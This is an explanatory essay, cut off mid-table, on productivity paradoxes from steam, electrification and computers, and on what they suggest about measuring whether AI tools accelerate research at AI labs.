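# Productivity paradoxes and the delayed effect of AI tools on AI research

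## What is a productivity paradox, and what would one look like in AI research?

A productivity paradox occurs when a technology is visibly in wide use but economic statistics show no gain from it. The standard example is the computer. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review for the New York Times, Robert Solow (1987) wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage. They said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since the result would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He noted that productivity growth had slowed during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution, in Japan as well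 as in the United States.

According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American output per hour of work grew 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. This slowdown increased the time it would take output per hour to double from about 21 years to 58. Economists proposed many explanations, and Triplett (1999) reviewed the common ones in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, beginning with the possibility that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense because they made up a small share of the capital stock. The paradox faded when productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s.

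The same question now applies to AI research. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use their own models to help build the next ones, and individual tasks such as writing code now go much faster, but this does not necessarily mean that better models arrive sooner. Factories ran on steam, and later on electric motors, for decades before national productivity rose much. AI research could see a similar delay, or faster work on individual tasks could never lead to faster progress overall.

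### Measuring productivity

Productivity is output per unit of input. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the American figures, defines two main measures in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Labour productivity is real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is real output divided by a weighted combination of inputs. These are capital and labour for broad sectors, plus energy, materials and services for single industries. A firm that gives every worker a second machine will probably raise its labour productivity, but it raises its total factor productivity only if output grows by more than the extra machines can account for.

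Growth accounting is the method for splitting output growth between these causes. It starts from a production function, Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of labour, and A is a multiplier for everything else that affects how much an economy gets out of its machines and workers. Two assumptions make the split possible: doubling both inputs doubles output, and competitive markets pay each input what one more unit of it would add. Capital's share of national income, written α, then serves as the weight on the growth of capital, and the remainder, 1 − α, as the weight on the growth of labour. With g for an annual growth rate:

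g(A) = g(Y) − α × g(K) − (1 − α) × g(L)

Here g(A) is the growth of total factor productivity. For example, an economy might have a capital share of 0.3 and, in one year, see output grow 3 percent, capital 4 percent and hours 1 percent. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. That leaves 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 percent for total factor productivity. Labour productivity grows faster, by about 3 − 1 = 2 percent, because capital per hour worked also rises.

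Now suppose that firms in this economy buy so many computers that capital grows 6 percent instead of 4, while output still grows 3 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.8 points of that growth, total factor productivity growth drops to 0.5 percent, and labour productivity growth stays the same. In the accounts, a computer paradox therefore appears as heavy spending, no extra output and a shrinking remainder. The American figures fit this pattern. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent in the period 1979 to 1994, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But the remainder also includes every error in measuring output, capital or hours, so a fall in it doesn't prove that the computers were useless.

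### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave such technologies three defining traits: they are pervasive, they can keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. The steam engine's most important early use was pumping water out of coal mines, but it also led to better factory machinery, steamships and railways, and eventually to standard time, which railways needed for their schedules. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) apply the three traits to AI and argue that machine learning is a strong candidate. Prediction plays some part in a very wide range of jobs, the systems improve as they take in more data, and advances in machine vision lead to other products, such as self-driving cars.

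A new technology takes longer to pay off when its gains depend on further inventions. A pump pays off as soon as the mine switches it on, but the gains from rail travel had to wait until people had worked out how to build a locomotive and had laid the track. Economists call the spending that a new technology needs before it pays off complementary investment, which includes equipment, new layouts, skills, software and ways of working.

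### From a faster task to a faster whole

A task-level gain is the time saved or output added on one kind of work, while an aggregate effect is a change in total output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate how much the two can differ in size. In 2016, about 3.5 million people in American private industry drove vehicles for a living. If self-driving technology let 1.5 million do the same work, output per driver would rise by a factor of 2.3. But private employers outside farming had 122 million workers and would still need 120 million for the same output, so their overall labour productivity would rise by a factor of only 122/120, or 1.7 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.17 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in annual figures. The calculation leaves out any inventions that might follow from self-driving vehicles, and for a general-purpose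 technology those matter more than the direct saving.

Coding in an AI lab raises the same difficulty. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked what this implies for a researcher's total output. Merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Even so, in all of the note's economic models, coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. Doubling each researcher's output also doesn't mean that a lab improves its models twice as fast, since experiments need computing power, which coding tools don't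 supply.

### The inputs and output of an AI lab

Looking for a productivity paradox in AI research requires a lab's equivalents of hours, capital and output. The inputs are researchers, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and computing power. Figures on these inputs have begun to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the share of research and development that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures measure effort, and a lab could hand half its work to agents without improving its models any faster.

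The output of AI research is better models. Researchers measure it either with a capability index, which combines many tests into one number, or by the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If a lab needed 100 units of computing power to reach a given score last year and needs 25 now, its methods have become four times as efficient, regardless of any change in its budget.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A statistical method from educational testing places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so that a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models share at least some benchmarks, the scale can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet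 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is capability, D is difficulty, and a is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25 percent on it and a model at 150 should score 72 percent.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents its method partly as a way to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause. The index records a level, so a lab's output in a given year is the number of points its best model gains that year. If a lab's output doubled, its line would climb twice as steeply. However, a doubled slope may not mean that output has doubled. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling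 assumptions set the spacing between scores, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The choice of tests matters too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's.

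Faster progress would not by itself show that AI tools had caused it, because labs also buy more chips and hire more people. Anthropic's safety policy handles this problem roughly as growth accounting does. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when the automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the difference. Whether Anthropic has reached it is an open question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

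If an accountant applied the formula to AI research and counted AI agents fully as an input, as national accounts count machines, the formula would subtract the agents' contribution along with those of the other inputs. Total factor productivity might then not change, however much the agents helped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this point about AI in national accounts. Anthropic's threshold avoids the problem by leaving the agents' contribution in the remainder. The chips that run the agents should still count as inputs, because chips running agents are unavailable for training models.

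### Four explanations for a missing gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented their paper in 2017, when the puzzle had returned. AI systems' error rates in labelling photographs had fallen from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, about the human rate. But American labour productivity had grown only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable data. They weigh four explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution and implementation lags.

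False hopes have plenty of precedents. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. But slow productivity growth is poor evidence that hopes for a new technology are false. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth over one ten-year period explains less than 1 percent of the variation in growth over the next. This removes an argument for pessimism but is not a reason for optimism. In an AI lab, false hopes would mean that agents speed up work that was never limiting model progress, and the index would keep rising at its old rate however good the agents became.

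If the explanation is mismeasurement, the gain exists but the statistics miss it. People spend a great deal of time on free online services that barely register in national output. But several studies, using different data and methods, found that such omissions were not the main cause of the slowdown. Statisticians also missed benefits in earlier eras, so mismeasurement could make growth appear to fall only if the error had grown. Mismeasurement is a greater concern for an AI lab, because its measures are newer and cover only part of what models do. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A lab whose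 agents improved only that later stage would see no gain on this measure. An index can also overstate gains if training concentrates on the skills its benchmarks cover.

Some firms can also make real gains that add little to the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this concentrated distribution and rent dissipation. Their examples are targeted online advertising and automated trading, two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, in which much of one firm's gain is another's loss. The gap between leading and average firms had widened, but as they say, uneven gains do not prove that firms waste enough in fighting over them to cancel the benefit. Among AI labs, this would happen if one lab pulled ahead by outbidding the others for chips and researchers, or if several labs used their agents to rediscover methods that a rival was keeping secret. Measurements inside one lab could then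 show a large gain while the best models in the field improved no faster than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to explain the paradox by implementation lags. It takes time to build up enough of a new technology to affect overall productivity, and more time to invent and install what it needs to work well. Online shopping had obvious promise in the late 1990s, but it made up only 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999 and took about two decades to approach 10 percent, while retailers built a distribution system and customers learned new habits. This explanation is appealing because it allows the technology to be as good as it looks and the statistics to be right. In an AI lab, a lag would mean that agents already write good code but the lab has yet to reorganise its testing, its review of results and its allocation of computing power around them. Or the lab may already have better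 methods that it won't use until its next large training run.

### Arrived, late or absent

These explanations imply three possible outcomes for AI research. AI tools may already be making models improve faster, even if poor measurement hides the gain. The gain may be delayed because complementary investments are unfinished. Or it may not come, because the tools speed up the wrong work or because labs gain only at each other's expense.

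Suppose that before a lab had useful agents, its index rose 10 points a year. A rise of 20 points this year, with no matching jump in computing power or staff, would suggest that the gain has arrived. A rise of 10 is harder to interpret, because the index will rise 10 points this year and next whether the gain is two years late or doesn't exist. Only in the third year will the two cases differ, with a rise of 20 points if the gain was delayed and 10 if there is none. Solow's complaint about *Manufacturing Matters* applies here, because someone who believes in the technology can answer any disappointing figure with "not yet" indefinitely. A claim of delay is testable only if the person making it specifies which investment is missing and roughly how long that investment should take.

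## Why did steam and electric power take decades to raise productivity?

Historians think electric power was slow to raise productivity in American factories because owners took decades to redesign them around electric motors. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, but their productivity grew slowly until about 1919 and then very fast in the 1920s. In the 1880s, owners began replacing steam engines with motors in existing factories, but most did not design factories around motors until after the First World War. David, in *Computer and Dynamo* (a dynamo is an electric generator), compared this history with that of the computer to persuade economists puzzled by slow productivity growth that it had a precedent.

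### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to reconstruct the change from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory of 1880, a single engine drove all the machines by turning iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts to the machines. In large plants, belts also carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could let fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and this took about a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or in the whole factory.

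The earliest electric factories kept all of this except the engine. The owner belted a large motor to the existing shafts, which engineers called electric line shaft drive. It suited small workshops because small steam engines wasted coal. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that engines of 5 to 10 horsepower typically burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while engines of 500 to 1,000 horsepower needed as little as 1.5 pounds. A workshop that bought current from a central station therefore benefited from the efficiency of a large engine. Big plants already had efficient engines, so motors saved them money mainly where cheap power was some distance away. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, took its electricity from a dam upriver, and one motor in its basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheaper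 power but kept the belts, the friction and the dependence on a few long shafts.

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to adopt this group drive. It had 43 motors for 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A plant could now stop one group while the others ran, and a breakdown affected only one shop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving reduced total cost by 0.75 percent at most. The machines still had to stand beneath a shaft and were driven by overhead belts.

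Unit drive eliminated the shafts by giving each machine its own motor. Idle machines then used no power, and workers no longer had to tighten belts or fill the thousands of drip oilers in a large plant. But the motors were expensive. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a group motor can be sized for their average load plus a margin, while a motor that drives one machine has to meet that machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. Even with the savings in energy, labour and materials, it was at best slightly cheaper than group drive. The difference could hardly have been large, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth.

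The main gain from electric driving was higher output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to it. Many were producing 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 25 percent rise in output from the same workforce means 20 percent fewer labour hours per unit, which is worth far more than any saving in coal. These were early adopters describing their own results at engineers' meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. They valued output more than power savings. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

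### Why the new layout came last

As long as a shaft drove the machines, the shaft determined where they stood. Group drive loosened this constraint, since an owner could bring related operations together in one shop and turn the shop in any direction. But Spaulding advised grouping machines that ran at similar speeds and with a steady load, and these were not necessarily the ones that a product needed in succession. With unit drive, the owner could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the rest.

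Clearing the shafts and belts from the ceiling mattered almost as much. Overhead cranes could now reach every part of a plant, and one engineer observed in 1895 that getting heavy work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Lamps and skylights replaced the belts that had blocked the light. Individual motors also held a steady speed, whereas belts had slipped, and they let a growing firm add a building without rehanging its shafts.

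The same change made single-storey factories practical. Every extra foot of shafting wasted power, which favoured compact buildings with several floors of machines close to the engine. Wires lose little power over such distances, so machines could be spread across one long floor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, point out that single-storey factories were also cheaper to build, because their walls did not have to support heavy shafting, and that materials moved through them faster and more reliably. But the owner of a multi-storey mill needed a new building, and often a larger site, to get these benefits, so this part of the gain had to wait for new construction.

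### When output rose

The table combines Devine's figures for the power that drove machinery in American factories with John Kendrick's productivity indexes, which Devine also reproduces.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Steam engines' share of power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
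| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour grew by 1.1 to 1.4 percent a year in each decade from 1889 to 1919, then by 5.6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital halved over the forty years to 1919, then rose by half over the next ten. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew only 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, then 5.3 percent a year until 1929 and just under 2 percent a year until 1937. Kendrick estimates that total factor productivity rose 76 percent in manufacturing over the 1920s, but only 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

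Part of this delay is arithmetic. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway adopted. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, so production switches over fastest in the middle years. For example, if electrified plants need 30 percent less labour and capital per unit of output, and electricity's share of power is also these plants' share of output, the average input per unit falls by 6 percent between 1899 and 1909 and by about 9 percent in each of the next two decades.

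This example explains a slow start, but its gains are as large in the 1910s as in the 1920s. Electricity's share of power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, yet almost all the productivity growth came in the 1920s. The number of motors therefore cannot be the whole explanation. What the motors drove probably mattered more. David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of motors that drove individual tools and machines.

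The date when unit drive became common is less certain than it might appear from the table, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which system. Devine uses engineers' debates, the design of machine tools, and the timing of cheap electricity to infer that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War. The horsepower figures also exaggerate the last stage of the change, because a factory that replaced one group motor with many small ones recorded several times as much electric capacity, even if it did the same work.

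### Why owners waited

Most owners already had a factory that worked. An owner deciding whether to rebuild compares the full cost of a new plant with only the running cost of the old one, because the money spent on the old plant is gone. Suppose labour, materials and power come to $10 per unit in an old plant and $8.50 in a new one, and paying for the new plant adds $2 per unit. Rebuilding would raise the owner's costs by 50 cents per unit. A firm with no plant has to pay for a building in either case, so it chooses the new design. Devine found this pattern among electric utilities, which had more success selling to firms building new facilities than to firms that already generated their own power. David and Wright consider the old plants the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s, when high investment produced many new factories.

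Electricity was also expensive. According to David, its inflation-adjusted price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902. It then fell by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, so it roughly halved and then more than halved again. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run, and utilities merged into regional networks that could keep those stations busy. In 1909 factories still generated their own current for 64 percent of their motor capacity, often with a steam engine in the basement. By 1919 they bought the current for 57 percent of it.

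Even an owner with a new building and cheap current needed suitable machines. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools to run from a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but operators could not easily vary their speed. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which each did one job at a nearly constant speed. A 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend.

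Engineers, too, had to find out what electric power was good for. In the 1890s most of them advised against unit drive except for the largest machines, because the total motor capacity it required seemed wasteful. Wengenroth (1993) explains in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was established, so its supporters had to find something that steam could not easily do. At first many of them expected a social benefit, the revival of small businesses and craft shops, rather than better large factories. By 1904 most observers thought unit drive would win for nearly all large tools. Yet in 1926 a General Electric engineer, F. H. Penney, still thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Some utilities tried to speed up the learning. In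 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation work free of charge.

### Wages and the surge of the 1920s

David and Wright argue that technology alone does not fully explain the surge in productivity in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, where growth had already been exceptionally fast in the previous decade. In the economist Arnold Harberger's terms, the growth was like yeast, which raises the whole loaf, rather than mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. A few separate inventions would have produced a surge led by a few industries, so the cause must have reached almost every industry. Electric power did, but so did a change in the labour market.

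In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants came to the United States each year. World War I interrupted this immigration, and legislation in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often.

David and Wright find that in the 1920s, the industries where labour productivity rose most also tended to be those where capital productivity rose most. The ratio of capital to output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, and fell further where electrification had gone further. High wages alone are a poor explanation, because when firms replace expensive workers with machines, output per worker normally rises while output per machine falls. Rebuilding factories would raise both, because a faster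 flow of materials keeps workers and machines busy.

In their account, wages and electrification also reinforced each other. A plant with a fast, continuous flow was easier to disrupt, so reliable, experienced workers became more valuable. Unit drive put the power supply at the machine, which gave each worker more room to specialise and use judgement. A firm moving into a new building could redesign its jobs at the same time as its floor plan.

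It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because the evidence is mostly correlations across industries in a single prosperous decade. Several other methods spread in the same years, including Ford's assembly line, mechanised handling of materials and continuous chemical processing. David and Wright treat these as part of electrification, although they accept that mechanised handling did not always require electricity. Management was also changing. Devine cites the Ford Motor Company, which bought mines, shipping and railways and within five years cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Unit drive may have helped inside the factories, but much of that saving must have come from coordinating the mines, ships and trains.

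### The same motors in Britain and Japan

British factories adopted the same technology under different conditions, so they provide a partial check. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. As in America, output rose relative to capital, and it did so in every group of manufacturing industries. The timing is consistent with a delay in the supply of power. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before.

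By the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. Labour costs, adjusted for prices, had also risen at nearly the same rate in both countries, about 4.5 percent a year from 1913 to 1924. Yet productivity growth sped up by only 1.3 percentage points in Britain, compared with about 5 in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with expensive labour, and that American high schools supplied workers who could read, calculate and learn a succession of new routines. In Britain apprenticeships were in decline and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them. This explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to test it, and British industry was also losing export markets in the 1920s and suffering from an overvalued pound.

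Japan electrified before it had finished mechanising. Small motors let small weaving sheds and match factories install machines without buying a steam engine, which is close to what early supporters of electricity in the West had hoped for. By 1930 the change was more complete in Japan than in the United States, even though unit drive cost more there too. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills put the extra cost of unit-drive equipment at 10 to 27 percent. Ryoshin Minami estimates that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew 2.2 percent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent in the 1930s. An older set of estimates shows growth slowing in the 1920s, so the Japanese surge is less certain than the American one.

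David and Wright conclude that followers can adopt a general-purpose technology faster than leaders because they can avoid the leaders' mistakes. The American delay was therefore long partly because the United States went first, and electric power need not always take that long to raise productivity.

### Steam had a different delay

Steam required much less reorganisation. When American manufacturers moved from water power to steam, mostly before 1870, they replaced the water wheel with an engine and kept the shafts and belts. Devine says they switched mainly because of direct costs and because an engine, unlike a river, was available anywhere and in any season. The change did not make a better factory layout possible.

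Steam was slow to affect national productivity. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) uses growth accounting to measure the contribution of steam in Britain and of electricity and computers in America. Besides growth in total factor productivity, the method counts capital deepening, which is an increase in the amount of new equipment per worker. This increase is weighted by the equipment's share of national income. If steam engines earned 1 percent of national income, for instance, and the number of engines per worker grew 5 percent a year, capital deepening would add only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. However good each engine is, capital deepening cannot raise national productivity much until the technology makes up a substantial part of the economy.

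Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's invention of the 1760s, and even then it was modest compared with that of computers and communications technology in the late twentieth century. Across the British economy, total factor productivity grew by only 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1860.

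The main cause of steam's delay was the engine. Watt's design worked at low pressure, and according to Crafts, steam realised its potential only with the high-pressure engines that arrived after 1850. Electric motors were reliable and efficient by the late 1880s, but factories were not suited to them, although cheap current also had to wait for better turbines. An AI lab could confuse these two kinds of delay. If agents don't raise its productivity, they may not yet be good enough, or the lab may not have reorganised around them.

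### Disputes over the record

Some of the disagreement is about whether "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Other economists had applied the term to everything from the water wheel to lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright worried that history might not be long enough for so many separate revolutions, though they still rank electricity high on the list. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) used historical patent citations to examine whether electricity belongs there. If it does, later inventors in many different fields should cite electrical patents. Citations are a reasonable guide to whether a technology prompts further inventions, but a poor guide to what happened inside factories. Owners could improve the layout of their machines without patenting anything, and David's explanation of the delay relies mainly on changes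 of that sort.

Triplett objected that electrification was no guide to how soon computers would raise productivity, because computer prices were falling much faster than electricity prices ever had. David replied with estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, while the price of electric power fell 7.0 percent a year from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the computer figure was too low. David answered that computers had not become more useful in proportion to their processor speed, because software had grown to absorb much of the extra speed.

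This reply is only partly convincing. David accepts that it is odd to compare six years with fifty, and proposes 1892 to 1902 as the equivalent early stage of electrification. But the price of power fell only 1.3 percent a year in that decade, so even on this fairer comparison, computers were getting cheaper much faster than power had. The stronger part of the reply is that price alone did not set the pace. It also depended on how hard it was to change everything around the motor, and a cheaper motor did not make a four-storey building easier to replace.

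Critics also said that computers had spread faster than electric motors. Motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 percent of factory power to 38 percent, while computers took 18 years to make the same advance as a share of the services of all business equipment. David prefers to count only the motors that drove tools and machinery. Their horsepower relative to total factory power grew 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computer share grew 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. These rates are close but not strictly comparable, because the computer figures include improvements in quality and the motor figures measure only horsepower.

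David did not put much weight on the match either, and warned that statistical resemblances of this kind are usually coincidences. He argued only that, around 1990, the history of electrification was a good reason not to give up on computers yet. That history could not show that a productivity surge was bound to follow, because a surge depended on decisions firms and governments had yet to make.

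## How was the computer paradox resolved?

Economists resolved the computer paradox only in part. Until the early 1990s, American firms owned too few computers to raise national productivity much, and a firm that bought them usually needed several years to get the full benefit. Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about ten years. But part of the revival came from making computers rather than using them, and growth later fell below its rate during the paradox years.

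### The American record

The table shows how fast American output per hour grew in four periods, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). The last column shows how long output per hour would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6% | 44 |
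| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 |

Other series give different rates, depending on which sectors they cover and when statisticians last revised them. Issues in Science and Technology, for example, gives 3.4 percent for almost the same post-war years as the first row. Both series slow sharply in the 1970s.

Productivity growth was especially weak just before the revival. David reports that output per hour grew only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point less than from 1972 to 1988. This further decline came while offices were filling up with personal computers. The oil shocks of the 1970s and the recession of the early 1980s had receded by then, so growth should have recovered if they had caused the slowdown.

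### Too few computers to matter

By the early 1990s many observers thought that companies had spent billions of dollars on information technology and were not getting their money's worth. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, concluded that there was no puzzle, only unrealistic expectations, because computers were still a small fraction of the capital stock. They reached this conclusion with growth accounting. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, repeat the calculation with newer data. From 1991 to 1995 the stock of computer hardware grew 17.5 percent a year and earned 1.4 percent of business income, which gives its contribution to output growth:

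17.5% × 0.014 = 0.245 percentage points a year

Business output grew 2.8 percent a year in that period, so hardware accounted for less than a tenth of the growth. Software and communication equipment together added about another 0.3 percentage points.

The income share is an estimate, because nobody can directly observe how much income a computer earns. Oliner and Sichel assume that a computer earns its owner the same net return as any other asset, after covering its depreciation and its fall in price. For a personal computer in 1997, they put the net return at 4 percent, depreciation at 30 percent and the loss in price at 34 percent, for a total of 68 percent. A $1,000 machine therefore had to earn $680 in a year to be worth buying. If all hardware earned 68 percent, an income share of 1.4 percent would correspond to a stock of computers worth only about 2 percent of a year's output.

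The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it assumes that computers earned a normal return. Even if firms had wasted half their spending on computers, the calculated contribution of hardware would be the same. David raised another objection, that the small stock of computers explains why they added little to growth, but not why total factor productivity growth collapsed. By his measure, it fell from an average of about 1.4 percent a year between 1890 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989. He also thought that a technology as widely useful as the computer should have benefited firms besides the one that bought it. If computers earned only a normal return, the absence of those wider benefits also needed explaining.

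### Output that the statistics missed

Other economists thought computers were already raising output in ways the statistics did not record. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its inventory and reorganised its warehouse around the system. The firm's total factor productivity then grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. The firm held far less stock of each product but used the space to carry more products, so its total inventory hardly changed. An analyst who looked only at total inventory would have concluded that the system had no effect.

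Many firms bought computers for benefits that price statistics capture badly. In 1997 Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked information systems managers at Fortune 500 companies why they were investing in computers. The managers ranked better products and new customers above lower costs, and four of their top five reasons concerned benefits such as quality and service.

Data on single firms avoid part of this problem. If customers value faster delivery, they pay more for it or buy more, and the firm's sales rise. But when several competitors make the same improvement at once, competition passes the benefit to customers, and it doesn't show up in any firm's revenue. Brynjolfsson and Hitt give the example of banks that all joined a network of cash machines. Some output therefore almost certainly goes unmeasured, but these examples do not show that the error had grown since 1973.

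### What firms gained, and when

Studies of individual firms could test whether computers paid off. Early studies were discouraging, including one of 60 business units in the early 1980s that found no effect on output. The results changed by the early 1990s, when researchers had data on more than 300 large firms. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2012), a review of this research, reports that a dollar's worth of computers generally adds more than 60 cents a year to a firm's output. Owning those computers costs about 42 cents a year, so they seemed to earn more than a normal return.

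*Computing Productivity* examined growth from 1987 to 1994 in about 600 of the thousand largest American firms, which together produced about 15 percent of national output. A survey company had counted and valued the computers at about 25,000 of the firms' sites, so the researchers did not have to guess how long firms kept their machines. They calculated how much of each firm's output growth was left over after accounting for labour and ordinary capital, then estimated how closely that remainder was related to growth in the firm's computers. They repeated the estimate for changes over one year, two years, and so on up to seven.

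Their results are elasticities, where 0.01 means that a firm with 1 percent more computers produces 0.01 percent more output. Computers made up about 1 percent of these firms' costs, so at an elasticity of 0.01 the computers just paid for themselves, and anything higher is a gain in productivity.

| Change measured over | Elasticity | Elasticity, allowing for year and industry | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
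| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.003 | 3,936 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | −0.004 | 2,775 |
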